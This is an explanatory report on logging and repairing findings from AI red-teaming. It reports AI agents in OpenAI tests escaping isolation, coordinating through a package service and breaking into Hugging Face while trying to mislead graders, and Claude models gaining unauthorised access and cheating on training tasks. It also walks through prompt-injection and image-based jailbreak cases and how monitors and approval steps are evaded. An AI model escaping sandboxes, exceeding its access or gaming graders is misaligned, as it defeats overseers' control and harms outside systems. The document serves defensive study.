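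The team also needs a test log that includes failed attacks, which don't belong in a catalogue of successes. Without the 154 failures, nobody could calculate the 23% success rate. The log also stops people from reading too much into a result with no successes, for which the upper end of the Wilson interval is z²/(n + z²). Twenty failures in 20 attempts are therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%, and 200 in 200 with up to about 2%. Failed attacks are also worth retrying on the next version, because retraining can bring a weakness back.

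### Who may read the catalogue?

A full catalogue of successful attacks is a set of tested instructions for attacking the company. Longpre and colleagues warn that any central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Their own system produces a report and sends it where the reporter chooses, without storing it centrally.

A red team needs to store its successful attacks, but it can split each entry into a part that many people can read and a part that few can. In GitLab's public CVE record, anyone can read which versions the flaw affects, but the links to the technical description and the exploit require permission. Inside a company, all the builders could see the type of weakness, the affected version, the harm and the severity. Only the red team, the people working on the repair and whoever decides on the remaining risk would need the documents that contain the attack. Whoever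 decides on the remaining risk should not have to ask the green team for access, because the green team has a conflict of interest.

Too much secrecy also does harm. Builders who can't run the attack can't tell whether they have stopped it. Other companies may have the same weakness, particularly if they use the same supplier's model, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. So the entry should record who outside the company already knows and when the restrictions end. People who receive reports called it critical to know whether a flaw was already public or soon would be, but only two of the 12 systems, CERT's and Google's, include a question about this.

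AI assistants' access to the record should be restricted too. The entry for the email assistant contains a working prompt injection, and any assistant that the company lets search its tickets might follow it. The red team should keep documents that contain working injections where no assistant can open them, and describe them in the ticket in its own words.

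## What should the green team record about a remediation?

In a remediation log, the green team records what it did about each finding, whether that worked and what risk remains. Writing only "fixed" is rarely enough for a machine learning model, because most remedies make an attack rarer but not impossible, and some also make the model worse at its intended task.

In the email assistant example, a hidden instruction made the assistant forward an invoice in 46 of 200 attempts. Suppose the builders then fine-tune the assistant's model, which means training it a little further, on examples of hidden instructions paired with the right response. They call the result version 3.3, and the red team tests it. The log entry might then look like this:

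| Field | Invented entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Linked finding | Hidden instruction in an attachment, 46 of 200 on version 3.2 | Red team |
| Cause, if known | The model confuses the user's request with text it reads; the application sends mail without asking | Green team |
| Change made | Fine-tuning on 3,000 new examples; no change to permissions | Green and yellow teams |
| Owner | One named engineer | Head of the project |
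| Deadline | 29 June, four weeks after the report | Whoever rated the severity |
| Retest | Original attack: 0 of 200. Revised attack: 12 of 200 | Red team |
| Side effects | Ordinary tasks completed: 893 of 1,000, down from 910 | Yellow team |
| Residual risk | A stranger can still sometimes get customers' names and bank details | Green team, checked by red |
| Accepted by | Nobody yet | A manager from outside the project |
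| State | Mitigated | Red team, after the retest |

Several people fill in the entry because the green team would otherwise judge its own work.

The team should be able to write "unknown" under cause. In ordinary software, a good attack report often identifies the faulty code. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an attacking program that logged the file, the code and the root cause, which helped a second program write repairs that passed regression tests. With a model, the engineer often has to guess the cause and should label it as a guess.

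The green team should describe the change in enough detail for somebody to undo it. If the team makes two changes at once, it should test them separately where it can. Otherwise nobody will know which one helped, and a later engineer may remove the wrong one to save money.

### From open to reopened

Five states are enough for most entries:

- Open: no change has yet reduced the risk.
- Mitigated: a change has made the attack rarer or less harmful, but some version of it still works too often.
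- Verified: the red team has rerun the original attack and tried new ones designed to get around the fix, and the success rate stayed below a limit the team had set beforehand.
- Accepted: a named person has agreed to live with the remaining risk until a stated date.
- Reopened: the attack works again, or somebody has found another way around the fix.

An untested fix leaves the entry open, even if its author is confident that it works. An entry can go straight from open to accepted if the harm is small and every remedy is expensive.

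"Accepted" is the easiest state to abuse because it lets a release go ahead without more work. An expiry date forces somebody to review the decision. The log should also keep test results and earlier states, since a manager deciding whether to accept a risk should know how many times the team has reopened the finding.

A remediation has no "closed" state because a verified result applies to one version of the model and its surrounding software, and the next version may behave differently.

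### Five kinds of remedy

Remedies differ mainly in which part of the system they change:

| What changes | Example | Main cost | Typical way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Remove poisoned examples or add examples of attacks | Finding or writing the examples, then retraining | The new data leave out some kinds of attack |
| Training | Teach the model to ignore planted instructions | Computing time, possible loss of ordinary ability | The model resists familiar attacks better than new ones |
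| Inputs and outputs | Filter attachments, or add a warning to the prompt | Delays, blocked harmless content | The attacker rewords the attack |
| Permissions | Stop the assistant from sending mail, or require approval | A less useful product, users' time | Another tool has the same effect, or users approve without looking |
| Availability of the feature | Turn off summaries of outside attachments | Users lose the feature | Old copies stay in use, or users find a riskier substitute |

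Changes to data and training usually go together. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives unusually detailed results for both. The company built a varied set of conversations in which a model used tools such as email, then used attack programs to plant instructions in the material the model would read. It trained Gemini 2.5 on responses in which the model completed the user's task without following those instructions.

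Three attack programs then tried to steal a passport number through an email tool and a calendar tool. Their average success rate across the six combinations of attack and tool was 89% against Gemini 2.0 and 42% against Gemini 2.5. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar. The strongest attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% on email, but only from 100% to 94.6% on the calendar. Another attack's success rate on the calendar fell from 98.6% to zero. So the training carried over to an unfamiliar tool, but it gave little protection there against the strongest attack.

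Kalin and colleagues expected a trade-off between performance and defence. Google DeepMind found no obvious loss of performance in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 1,392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard, and so matched other top models at the time. That's reassuring about general quality, but a model can get worse at one kind of task without an obvious drop in its overall score, so a company still has to test the work its own customers do.

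Filters are often quicker to install than a retrained model. Google DeepMind tried one that flagged statistically unusual text, set so that it would wrongly flag 1% of harmless content. The best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. At that rate of false alarms, an assistant that read 300 harmless documents a day would raise about three. In the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also warns against lists of forbidden phrases. These lists have the same weakness as the Agent Threat Rules described earlier.

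A short warning in the prompt, telling Gemini 2.0 not to reveal private information, did much better than the filter. It cut the success rate of the strongest calendar attack to 10.8%. Combining the warning with the retrained Gemini 2.5 brought the rate to 6.2%, lower than either remedy achieved alone. The position of the warning seems to matter a lot. The successful warning came after the untrusted text, whereas Google DeepMind's attempt to explain prompt injection to the model before that text helped only slightly. A log entry that reads "added a warning" would omit the position, which is probably why the warning worked.

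The warning has a drawback, though, because some users want an assistant to share private information, such as a passport number with a travel agent. Google DeepMind also suspects that the warning suits its simple tests, in which the attacker needed only one extra action from the model, and might work less well against longer attacks.

### Limiting what the model can do

Changes to permissions don't depend on the model recognising an attack. David C recommends concentrating on safeguards outside the language model that restrict its actions. He cites the rule that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't send mail from your account, so your assistant shouldn't be able to send any while reading a stranger's message.

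The rule would stop the invoice theft, but it would also stop the assistant from reading a customer's question and sending a reply. According to The Record, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends a less drastic option, giving an agent temporary permissions for one task instead of all its user's permissions. An assistant asked for a summary would then be allowed only to read the message.

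Restrictions of this kind can fail when the team overlooks a tool. An assistant that can't send mail could still put private information into a calendar event that an outsider can see. The log should therefore list every tool that could cause the same harm, including those the red team didn't use.

If the remaining risk is intolerable, David C suggests that the task may not be suitable for a language model at all. A company might also withdraw a feature temporarily by returning to an earlier version of the model, revoking some customers' access or switching off an agent's tools while it works on a better remedy. Gekker and colleagues want organisations to decide in advance who has the authority to take such steps, which is sensible because an engineer who discovers an attack outside working hours may not feel able to disable a popular product. Returning to an earlier version can bring back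 weaknesses that the newer one fixed, so the team has to check the log first.

### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model makes no such separation, so David C thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. He calls language models "inherently confusable" and expects prompt injection to remain a residual risk that somebody has to manage.

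OpenAI has said much the same. Its post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which Fortune (2025) quoted in December, calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is OpenAI's browser and is unrelated to MITRE's ATLAS. The post also describes how OpenAI uses automated red teaming to find particular attacks and patch them before criminals can use them. A company can keep stopping individual attacks in this way without removing the weakness behind them.

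Other weaknesses in models have lasted even longer. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have studied adversarial examples for image classifiers for over a decade and made little progress. It compares such problems to two in conventional security. Spectre is a family of flaws in modern processors that can expose secret data, and nobody has a general patch for it. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send internet traffic, is insecure but too entrenched to replace. In both cases, the industry patches known attacks where it can, makes new ones harder to carry out and adds other layers of protection.

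Sinha and colleagues propose recording an unpatchable weakness as a class and each implementation of it as a separate vulnerability, following the division between CWE and CVE. For the email assistant, the class might be "the model follows instructions in material it reads". The hidden instruction in an attachment would be one instance, and a similar instruction in a calendar invitation would be another if it needed its own fix. The team could verify that either instance was fixed while the class stayed open.

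The class record would hold what applies to every instance, such as a list of exposed products, the protections that have helped and the date of the next review. When someone finds a better protection, the team can look up every instance it might help. The team can also check a new product against the class before anyone attacks it.

In the paper's example of a weakness reappearing, researchers found a way to extract training data and reported it to OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. A private log at OpenAI wouldn't have prevented this, so the case supports sharing reports between companies more than it supports any way of filing them. Sinha and colleagues argue for separate records but have not tested whether these lead to better repairs.

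If the log contains only the class, "unpatchable" can also become an excuse to accept the whole problem and overlook an easy improvement such as the confirmation step. However, developers of open-source models have fewer options after release, because they can't change or recall copies that other people have downloaded. Sinha and colleagues suggest that such cases may need coordination with more of the people affected and a longer period before disclosure.

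### How long should a repair take?

Gekker and colleagues suggest deadlines that depend on severity, such as two weeks for urgent vulnerabilities and four weeks for high-priority ones, followed by a retest to check that the fix works. These deadlines illustrate what a future standard might contain, and the paper has no data on how long repairs take. It discusses demanding red-team exercises for AI labs that face attackers as capable as a well-funded state. Three of its twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI companies. The paper discloses this, and RAND, where several of the others work, put it through independent review.

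Two weeks may be more than enough to change a permission but much too short to retrain a model, because the team has to collect examples, train the model, test its ordinary performance and let the red team attack it. The team can set two deadlines instead. For example, the builders of the email assistant could switch off sending on the day of the report and then take four weeks to find a remedy that lets them switch it on again.

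The deadline should be for passing the retest, because a team that only has to install something by then may install something useless. If the team misses the deadline, whoever can accept the risk or withdraw the feature should decide what to do. The owner shouldn't be able to change the deadline alone, and the original date should stay in the log. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement depends on company policy or regulation.

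They also want standards for when to respond to a finding by changing the system's design instead of adding another patch, though they leave the criteria to others. A simple rule would be to stop retraining once two revised attacks have succeeded despite it, and to change permissions instead. The standards would also cover weaknesses that a red team identifies but can't exploit during the exercise. Such a weakness isn't yet a finding, but the green team may still want to take a low-effort precaution and record why.

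### Attackers who know about the fix

Rerunning the original attack is an easy test to pass, particularly if the builders used it to design the repair. An adaptive retest is harder to pass because the attackers know about the defence and change their attack to suit it.

Google DeepMind did both kinds of test. Before developing new attacks against Gemini 2.5, it tested the model on 1,799 prompts containing attacks that its programs had developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks had succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% of the time on the new one. The company says it would have overestimated the new model's robustness if it had stopped there. Attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 itself reached the 94.6% success rate in the calendar test. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the 1,799 prompts covered five tools and the 94.6% comes from the strongest attack on one. But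 a customer who heard only about the 18% would have badly underestimated the risk.

Academic defences have had the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Once the attackers adapted, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The paper gave the attackers plenty of computing power because it was testing whether the defences could fail, not how much computation it would take to beat them.

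A company also cares how much an attack costs, because many criminals will give up on an expensive one. The retest record should therefore include what the attackers knew about the fix, how long they worked and how many attempts they made. Finding no successful attacks in an afternoon is much weaker evidence than finding none in a month. Adaptive tests aren't always expensive, though. Google DeepMind estimated that a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to create.

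NIST similarly concluded from its experiments with AI agents that red teaming can reveal other weaknesses even after a new system has dealt with the known attacks. Outsiders can help when a company's own red team runs out of ideas. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends judging security under pressure through competitions in which participants develop new attacks on models and their defences.

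The red team should still run the old attack alongside the adapted one. When Google DeepMind compared old and adapted versions of three attack programs against eight defences, the old version did better in 8 of the 24 cases. The company suspects that some defended models gave the attack programs poor feedback about which changes were helping. An adaptive attack may therefore fail only because the attacker got stuck.

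The team should also keep some attacks out of the training data, because a model may learn to resist only the particular attacks it was trained on. Google DeepMind used different tools, conversations and private details for training and testing, but the same attack programs for both. It says nobody can measure how much the training protects against unknown attacks.

### Testing version 3.3

The red team begins by running the original ten wordings on version 3.3 of the email assistant, 20 times each, and all 200 attempts fail. If the true average success rate were p, the chance of this would be at most (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls below 5% when p is more than about 1.5%. So 1.5% is a 95% upper bound. (The Wilson interval used for the original finding gives nearly 2%, because it allows for error in both directions.)

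The bound applies to the average of those ten wordings and doesn't cover wordings the red team didn't try.

The red team then reads a description of the fine-tuning and revises the attack. This time it prepares 200 different documents and uses each once, which avoids the earlier problem with repeated wordings. Twelve attempts succeed, a rate of 6% (95% interval about 3.5% to 10%). If the attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 20 different documents would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.94²⁰).

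The green team would be wrong to report that the fix cut the success rate from 23% to 6%, because those figures come from different attacks. The red team should also try the revised attack on version 3.2. If it works in 60 of 200 attempts, the fine-tuning has helped against it. If it works in only 12, the fine-tuning stopped the original attack but made no visible difference to the revised one.

The side effects need some care as well. The assistant completed 910 of 1,000 ordinary tasks before the change and 893 afterwards. If the yellow team used different tasks each time, the 95% interval for the change runs from 9 fewer failures per 1,000 tasks to 43 more, so there may have been no harm at all. If it used the same tasks, it can count the ones whose results changed. Suppose 40 tasks that used to work now fail, and 23 that used to fail now work. The interval is then

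17 ± 1.96√(40 + 23 − 17²/1,000)

or about 1 to 33 extra failures per 1,000 tasks. That's better evidence of a small decline, and the builders can read through the 40 new failures to find out why. If many of them involve forms with legitimate instructions, the model has probably become too suspicious.

The entry reads "mitigated" because the fine-tuning stopped the original attack but not the revised one. Suppose the team had decided before the retest that an attack on customers' bank details must succeed less than 1% of the time. The 6% rate and even the lower end of its interval are above that limit, so the entry can't read "verified". Nobody has accepted the risk either. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the red team would need about 300 attempts without a success.

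### Asking before sending

The yellow team could now add the confirmation step. When the assistant tries to send a message, ordinary code holds it, shows the user the recipient and attachments, and waits for them to click a button that the model cannot press.

A theft now succeeds only if the model follows the instruction and the user approves the message. If the revised attack gets the model to follow the instruction 6% of the time and users approve a share q of the resulting messages, the theft succeeds at a rate of 0.06 × q. That rate is 0.6% if users approve one message in ten, and still 6% if they approve every message.

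The team has to measure q, preferably with people who are busy with other work and don't know which messages are part of the test. Gekker and colleagues warn that having to approve many actions started by AI agents can tire people until they approve everything automatically. A person who sends 40 messages a day through the assistant would see 40 requests, nearly all harmless. Asking only about new recipients outside the company would make requests rarer and easier to take seriously. Gekker and colleagues also suggest drawing attention to the riskiest part of a proposed action, which here would be the unfamiliar address.

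A second AI agent would be a poor replacement for the user. Gekker and colleagues point out that agents trained on similar data may make the same mistakes and be vulnerable to the same attack.

Confirmation works the same way however the attacker words the instruction, but it protects only outgoing mail. It also makes the assistant slower to use, which the green team should record as a side effect.

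The log should record both how often the model obeys and how often invoices leave. Otherwise somebody might later remove the confirmation step to please users, believing the assistant has become safe without it. The entry still reads "mitigated" after the step is added, unless the red team finds that the complete assistant now meets the 1% limit. If it doesn't, a manager can accept the remaining risk for a set period, such as three months, or keep the sending feature switched off.

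### Regression tests after retraining

A regression test checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Because retraining can change any of a model's answers, the team needs to repeat its tests of ordinary tasks and rerun the attacks from earlier findings. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* includes a check for new problems among the steps that should follow a finding, and says that red teaming without such follow-up is merely "performative".

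The same tests are needed when a supplier updates a model, even if the new version is better at everything else. Google DeepMind tested successive versions of Gemini from early 2024 onward and found that their resistance to prompt injection didn't improve along with their general abilities. Some newer models were easier to attack, perhaps because they were better at following instructions, including the attacker's.

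The number of tests grows with the log. With 50 old findings and 200 attempts for each, every release needs 10,000 attempts. The team could start with 20 attempts per finding and do the full 200 only for the most severe ones. If the original attack on the email assistant came back at its old rate of 23%, two runs of each wording would almost certainly reveal it. But if the revised attack succeeds 6% of the time, there is about a 29% chance that 20 attempts would miss it, so the shorter test is a poor choice for a finding that involves bank details.

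Running many tests also produces false alarms. If the team makes 50 comparisons, each with a 5% chance of wrongly showing a decline, it should expect two or three false alarms even when nothing has changed. It should repeat any test that gives a surprising result before asking engineers to spend a week investigating.

If the attack has really returned, the team should reopen the existing entry and add the new version and results. Starting a new entry would hide that the first remedy didn't last, and the next engineer might try the same remedy again.

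## How do AI developers assign this work?

Microsoft and NVIDIA each have an "AI red team", and Anthropic has a "Frontier Red Team". The people who fix the problems these teams find usually go by other names. At Microsoft they are the product teams, and at Anthropic some of them work on the Safeguards team.

Green does appear in the names of security products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* describes a group of Microsoft AI agents in which red ones look for ways to attack a customer's systems, blue ones work out which findings matter, and green ones "take corrective action". Google released similar agents in May 2026. The green agents' job is similar to that of the green team Kalin and colleagues propose, but the agents protect a customer's systems and aren't part of a team developing a model.

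### Who does each job?

The table divides the work into four jobs, regardless of what each company calls the people who do them. "Not stated" means that the company documents discussed in this section don't contain an answer. "Not checked" means that the company may have given one elsewhere.

| Company | Attacks | Fixes | Checks the fix | Decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AI Red Team, outside testers | Product teams | Central review before release; who reruns the attack is not stated | Central review has a part; final decision-maker not checked |
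| NVIDIA | AI red team | Red team helps; owner of the fix not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Security and red-team staff | Security, safety and research teams | Outside firms checked parts; internal retester not stated | Safety Advisory Group advises the leadership, and a board committee oversees safety |
| Anthropic | Safeguards and alignment teams, outside testers | Security, safeguards and alignment teams, owners of training tasks | Monitoring staff, some outside testers | Not checked |
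| Google | Google DeepMind, in its prompt injection work | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Not checked |
| Meta | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Google DeepMind built the attacks on Gemini described earlier, retrained the model and attacked it again, but different people may have done each job. Meta offers Purple Llama's tests and safeguards to other developers, but that doesn't show who does the work inside Meta.

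Anthropic spreads the work over several teams. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* treats security (preventing theft or sabotage of models), safeguards (preventing dangerous use) and alignment (preventing a model from causing harm by itself) as separate areas, and says people will have to coordinate across departments. According to its *Voluntary commitments*, the Safeguards team tests models with outside experts on a range of policy topics. Another Anthropic page describes a research team that develops training to make Claude honest and harmless, and also tests whether it is. Those researchers know best what the training was for, but they are partly judging their own work, like the green team in the 2021 proposal.

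### Microsoft's 100 products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI Red Team, which the company set up in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team tested more than 100 products in more than 80 operations. Some products were models on their own, and others were applications that connect a model to a user's files or other software.

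Testers start from the harm a system could cause. They ask what it can do and where people will use it, choose the outcomes that would matter most, and work backwards to how somebody could cause them. The same model needs different tests for writing stories than for summarising patients' records. Testers can also skip attacks that rely on abilities the model lacks. For example, a small model that can't read base64, a way of encoding text, won't follow instructions written in it.

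For each attack, the team records the system, the "actor", the tactics, techniques and procedures used, the weakness exploited and the impact. It uses ATT&CK and ATLAS categories where they fit. The actor can be an ordinary user as well as an attacker. In one operation, testers played distressed people talking to a chatbot. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without mentioning gender, repeated each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker has worked to produce it.

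Simple attacks often succeeded. One model that could read images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers put the instructions in an image. Some longer attacks combined several simple steps. In one, the testers used prompts in a language with little training text to find the names of internal functions. They then planted an instruction that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to take private user data.

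According to a diagram caption in the paper, the red team only identifies risks, while product teams have the resources to develop mitigations. The Office of Responsible AI helps define which content counts as harmful, and partner teams run standard safety benchmarks. This lets the red team spend its time on unfamiliar problems, but it also means the red team has to pass its findings to another group before anyone fixes the problems.

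Bullwinkel and colleagues don't specify a reporting form, a deadline or who reruns the attack after a repair. Only one of their five case studies includes a repair. In that case, the testers found that a video application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for processing video. An attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the server to contact internal systems. The application's operators updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. The isolation is probably the more lasting improvement, because it also limits the damage from future flaws in FFmpeg. The paper doesn't report whether the testers tried another malicious file afterwards.

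Microsoft instead put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call "break-fix cycles". They suggest that continual purple teaming may work better than a single round, since a repair can introduce new risks. Their argument from experience is reasonable, but they give no success rates from before and after the repairs.

### Microsoft's later accounts

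Microsoft's red team carried out 67 operations in 2024, according to DIGIT, and more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026. The periods differ and one operation can cover several products, but the red team can't have attacked most of these products and features itself. Microsoft reported under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that it uses this central team to test its highest-risk systems before release.

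Product engineers also need tests they can run themselves. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) announced RAMPART, an open-source tool that turns red-team findings and incidents into regression tests, which engineers can run automatically whenever they change an agent's code. A separate central process then verifies that teams have addressed the risks, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*. This is a useful check on the product teams, but it reviews their evidence rather than attacking the product again.

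Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) gives more information about repairs than the 2025 paper. After a year of attacks on AI agents, the red team added seven failure categories to its list. One covers agents that reveal their own tools and rules, often just because a tester asks. This is mostly embarrassing in a chatbot, but in an agent it can show an attacker how the system is laid out.

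The weakness that testers exploited most consistently was human approval, the protection suggested earlier for the email assistant. They wore people down with repeated requests, got agents to act without asking, or divided a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. Microsoft recommends five changes:

- Ordinary code should decide when to ask for approval, so that the model can't skip the question.
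- The request should describe what the software is about to do, based on the actual command and not on the agent's account of it.
- Users should see the separate parts of a combined action.
- Actions that are harder to undo should need stronger approval.
- A monitor should look for unusual numbers or patterns of approval requests, which may mean that someone is trying to wear users down.

These changes are much more specific than "keep a human in the loop", and a product team could start on them straight away. But Microsoft describes the attacks' success rate only in terms such as "very high frequency", so readers can't tell how much the changes help.

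### NVIDIA's mixed team

NVIDIA built its red team around a mixture of skills. In *NVIDIA AI Red Team: An Introduction*, NVIDIA describes a group of data scientists and security professionals who specialise in attacks. Their assessments have four parts:

- **Reconnaissance:** finding out what systems exist and how an attacker could reach them.
- **Technical vulnerabilities:** looking for ordinary software flaws.
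- **Model vulnerabilities:** trying attacks such as extraction and poisoning.
- **Harm and abuse:** looking for ways in which people could misuse the model or it could treat them badly.

A company could give the first two parts to its existing security testers, the third to machine learning researchers and the fourth to its responsible AI staff. NVIDIA prefers to put these people on the same team or neighbouring ones. It says they learn from each other, with security testers contributing to academic papers and data scientists being credited with CVEs. This suggests they have broadened their skills, but NVIDIA doesn't compare how many weaknesses mixed and separate teams find.

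One of its examples shows why mixing model specialists and security testers could help. An application passes a language model's output to a Python command that runs any code it receives. A model specialist might see a prompt injection problem and try to retrain the model, while a security tester might see that the application doesn't check its input. If they work together, they can record one finding and choose the easier fix.

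NVIDIA puts each finding on a shared map of the company's systems. The map has security rules at the top, technology and networks in the middle, and the stages of developing a model at the bottom, from first discussions to retirement. It helps the team see what else a weakness might affect, because a break-in at one stage can spread to the next.

Researchers often save models as "pickles", Python files that can run hidden code when someone opens them. As a partial remedy, NVIDIA suggests allowing pickles during development but blocking them elsewhere, and converting finished models to a safer format such as ONNX. Researchers can then keep using pickles for convenience without exposing the company's most sensitive systems.

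NVIDIA's red team helps to mitigate risks as well as identify them, so it works closer to the repair than Microsoft's does. Its introduction also says that a system should break the company's security rules only if management has approved an exception. This resembles the "accepted" state in a remediation log. But NVIDIA doesn't explain who owns each repair, who retests it or who can stop a release. (It returned to the subject in 2025 with a post called *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, which *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* cites.)

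### Two published remediation records

Companies rarely publish much about what they did after a finding, but OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in August 2026.

In July, AI agents in an OpenAI security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, while looking for solutions to the test. Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems from a test environment that an outside tester had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported a fourth incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

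OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed on 31 August. Neither is a complete log, but both cover many of the same fields:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Changes already made | Blocked the test; shut down the research model behind most of the attack; removed the service that agents had used to escape | Added a monitor that stops suspicious actions; isolated high-risk tests better; set rules for outside testers |
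| Changes still under way | Wider monitoring; a tool for stopping any test; clearer decision rights | Review of some training tasks; updated monitors for others |
| Owners | Teams and committees | Teams |
| Dates | Often to the minute for the incident; none for finishing the remaining work | Mostly months or weeks; none for finishing the remaining work |
| Company's own checks | Tried newer safeguards on records of the incident and in new tests | Searched records of recent tests for escapes |
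| Outside checks | Completed for parts of the incident | Independent review planned |

### OpenAI's first repair

According to OpenAI's timeline, there were several chances to stop the agents earlier. The tests used Artifactory, a service that let agents download software packages without direct access to the internet. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced the activity to a security test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

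The service failed on 4 July, and the next day staff found that someone or something had gained administrator access. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed a password that agents had shared and blocked the routes the agents had used. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, about 35 hours after the failed attempts, agents reached the internet through the service again and went on to exploit another previously unknown flaw.

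OpenAI had blocked the old route, but the agents still had a reason to look for another and a service where they might find one. The repair needed an adaptive retest like the one described in the previous section. It also needed the earlier observations, because the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't yet know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reported that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

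Even the research model's shutdown needed checking. On 23 July, staff reported that they had stopped all work involving the model family behind most of the attack, but six days later they found another version still running.

OpenAI's evidence for its newer protections is encouraging but limited. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. In preliminary experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's commercial products. Showing that a monitor would have caught a known incident is like rerunning the original attack, though. The agents had also tried to mislead the software that graded their work, so the next test should include agents that try to avoid the monitor. (OpenAI found no case in which they altered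 the logs that its monitors see.)

Outsiders checked parts of the account. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings, and the maker of Artifactory worked with OpenAI to test its patches. METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI research organisations, examined the agents' behaviour. But OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore left out the decisions in May and June that let the tests continue.

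OpenAI plans to specify which teams must respond to such incidents, and who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. It already expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false. That's a better default than in June, when the test continued after staff had traced the alert to it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board have reviewed the repairs, but the incident report doesn't give their conclusions.

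### Anthropic's account of causes

Anthropic says its mistake was to rely mainly on one protection in its tests, the correct set-up of the test environment. When its new monitor detects an attempt to probe or escape from the environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic then searched the records of recent tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own isolated environments to reach outside resources. It also found that staff had made mistakes in setting up these environments. Models had used some of these mistakes, but had not compromised outside systems. Disclosing the mistakes makes the result more believable than a plain statement that all was well, but only an outside review can show whether the search missed anything.

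Some of the work in Anthropic's post began before the July incidents, so it was not a response to them. In April, the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, such as broken instructions or ways for a model to earn rewards by cheating. Staff had to certify each repaired task before using it again. That spring, Anthropic also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it says the security work overlooked tests, especially those run by outsiders.

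The checks on the repaired training tasks weren't entirely reliable either. Automated monitors flagged some flawed tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing warnings. It would also help to record who dismissed each warning and why, so that someone else could check a sample.

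Anthropic tested one possible cause by training a model on 80 tasks in which models had cheated or could have cheated, then putting it through simulated security tests. The model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack simulated companies. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't behave as badly. The experiment shows that flawed training can produce this kind of behaviour, but not how much flawed training contributed to the three incidents Anthropic reported, in which Claude didn't have to break out of anything.

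### Who sets the limits of a test?

Both accounts suggest that somebody other than the testers should approve a test's limits, as the white team does in a security exercise. Testers have to switch off some safeguards to measure what a model can do, and longer runs may reveal more. But OpenAI found that agents given more time to reason were more likely to join the message board. People who need a high or complete score have a reason to accept that risk.

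The person approving the test should first check whether the tasks are possible. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, and no model had solved 198 (22%) of them. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one [(93/198) ÷ (7/700)]. Some of the unsolved tasks may just have been difficult, but an agent that can't finish a task honestly can still look for the answer elsewhere. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every task has a solution.

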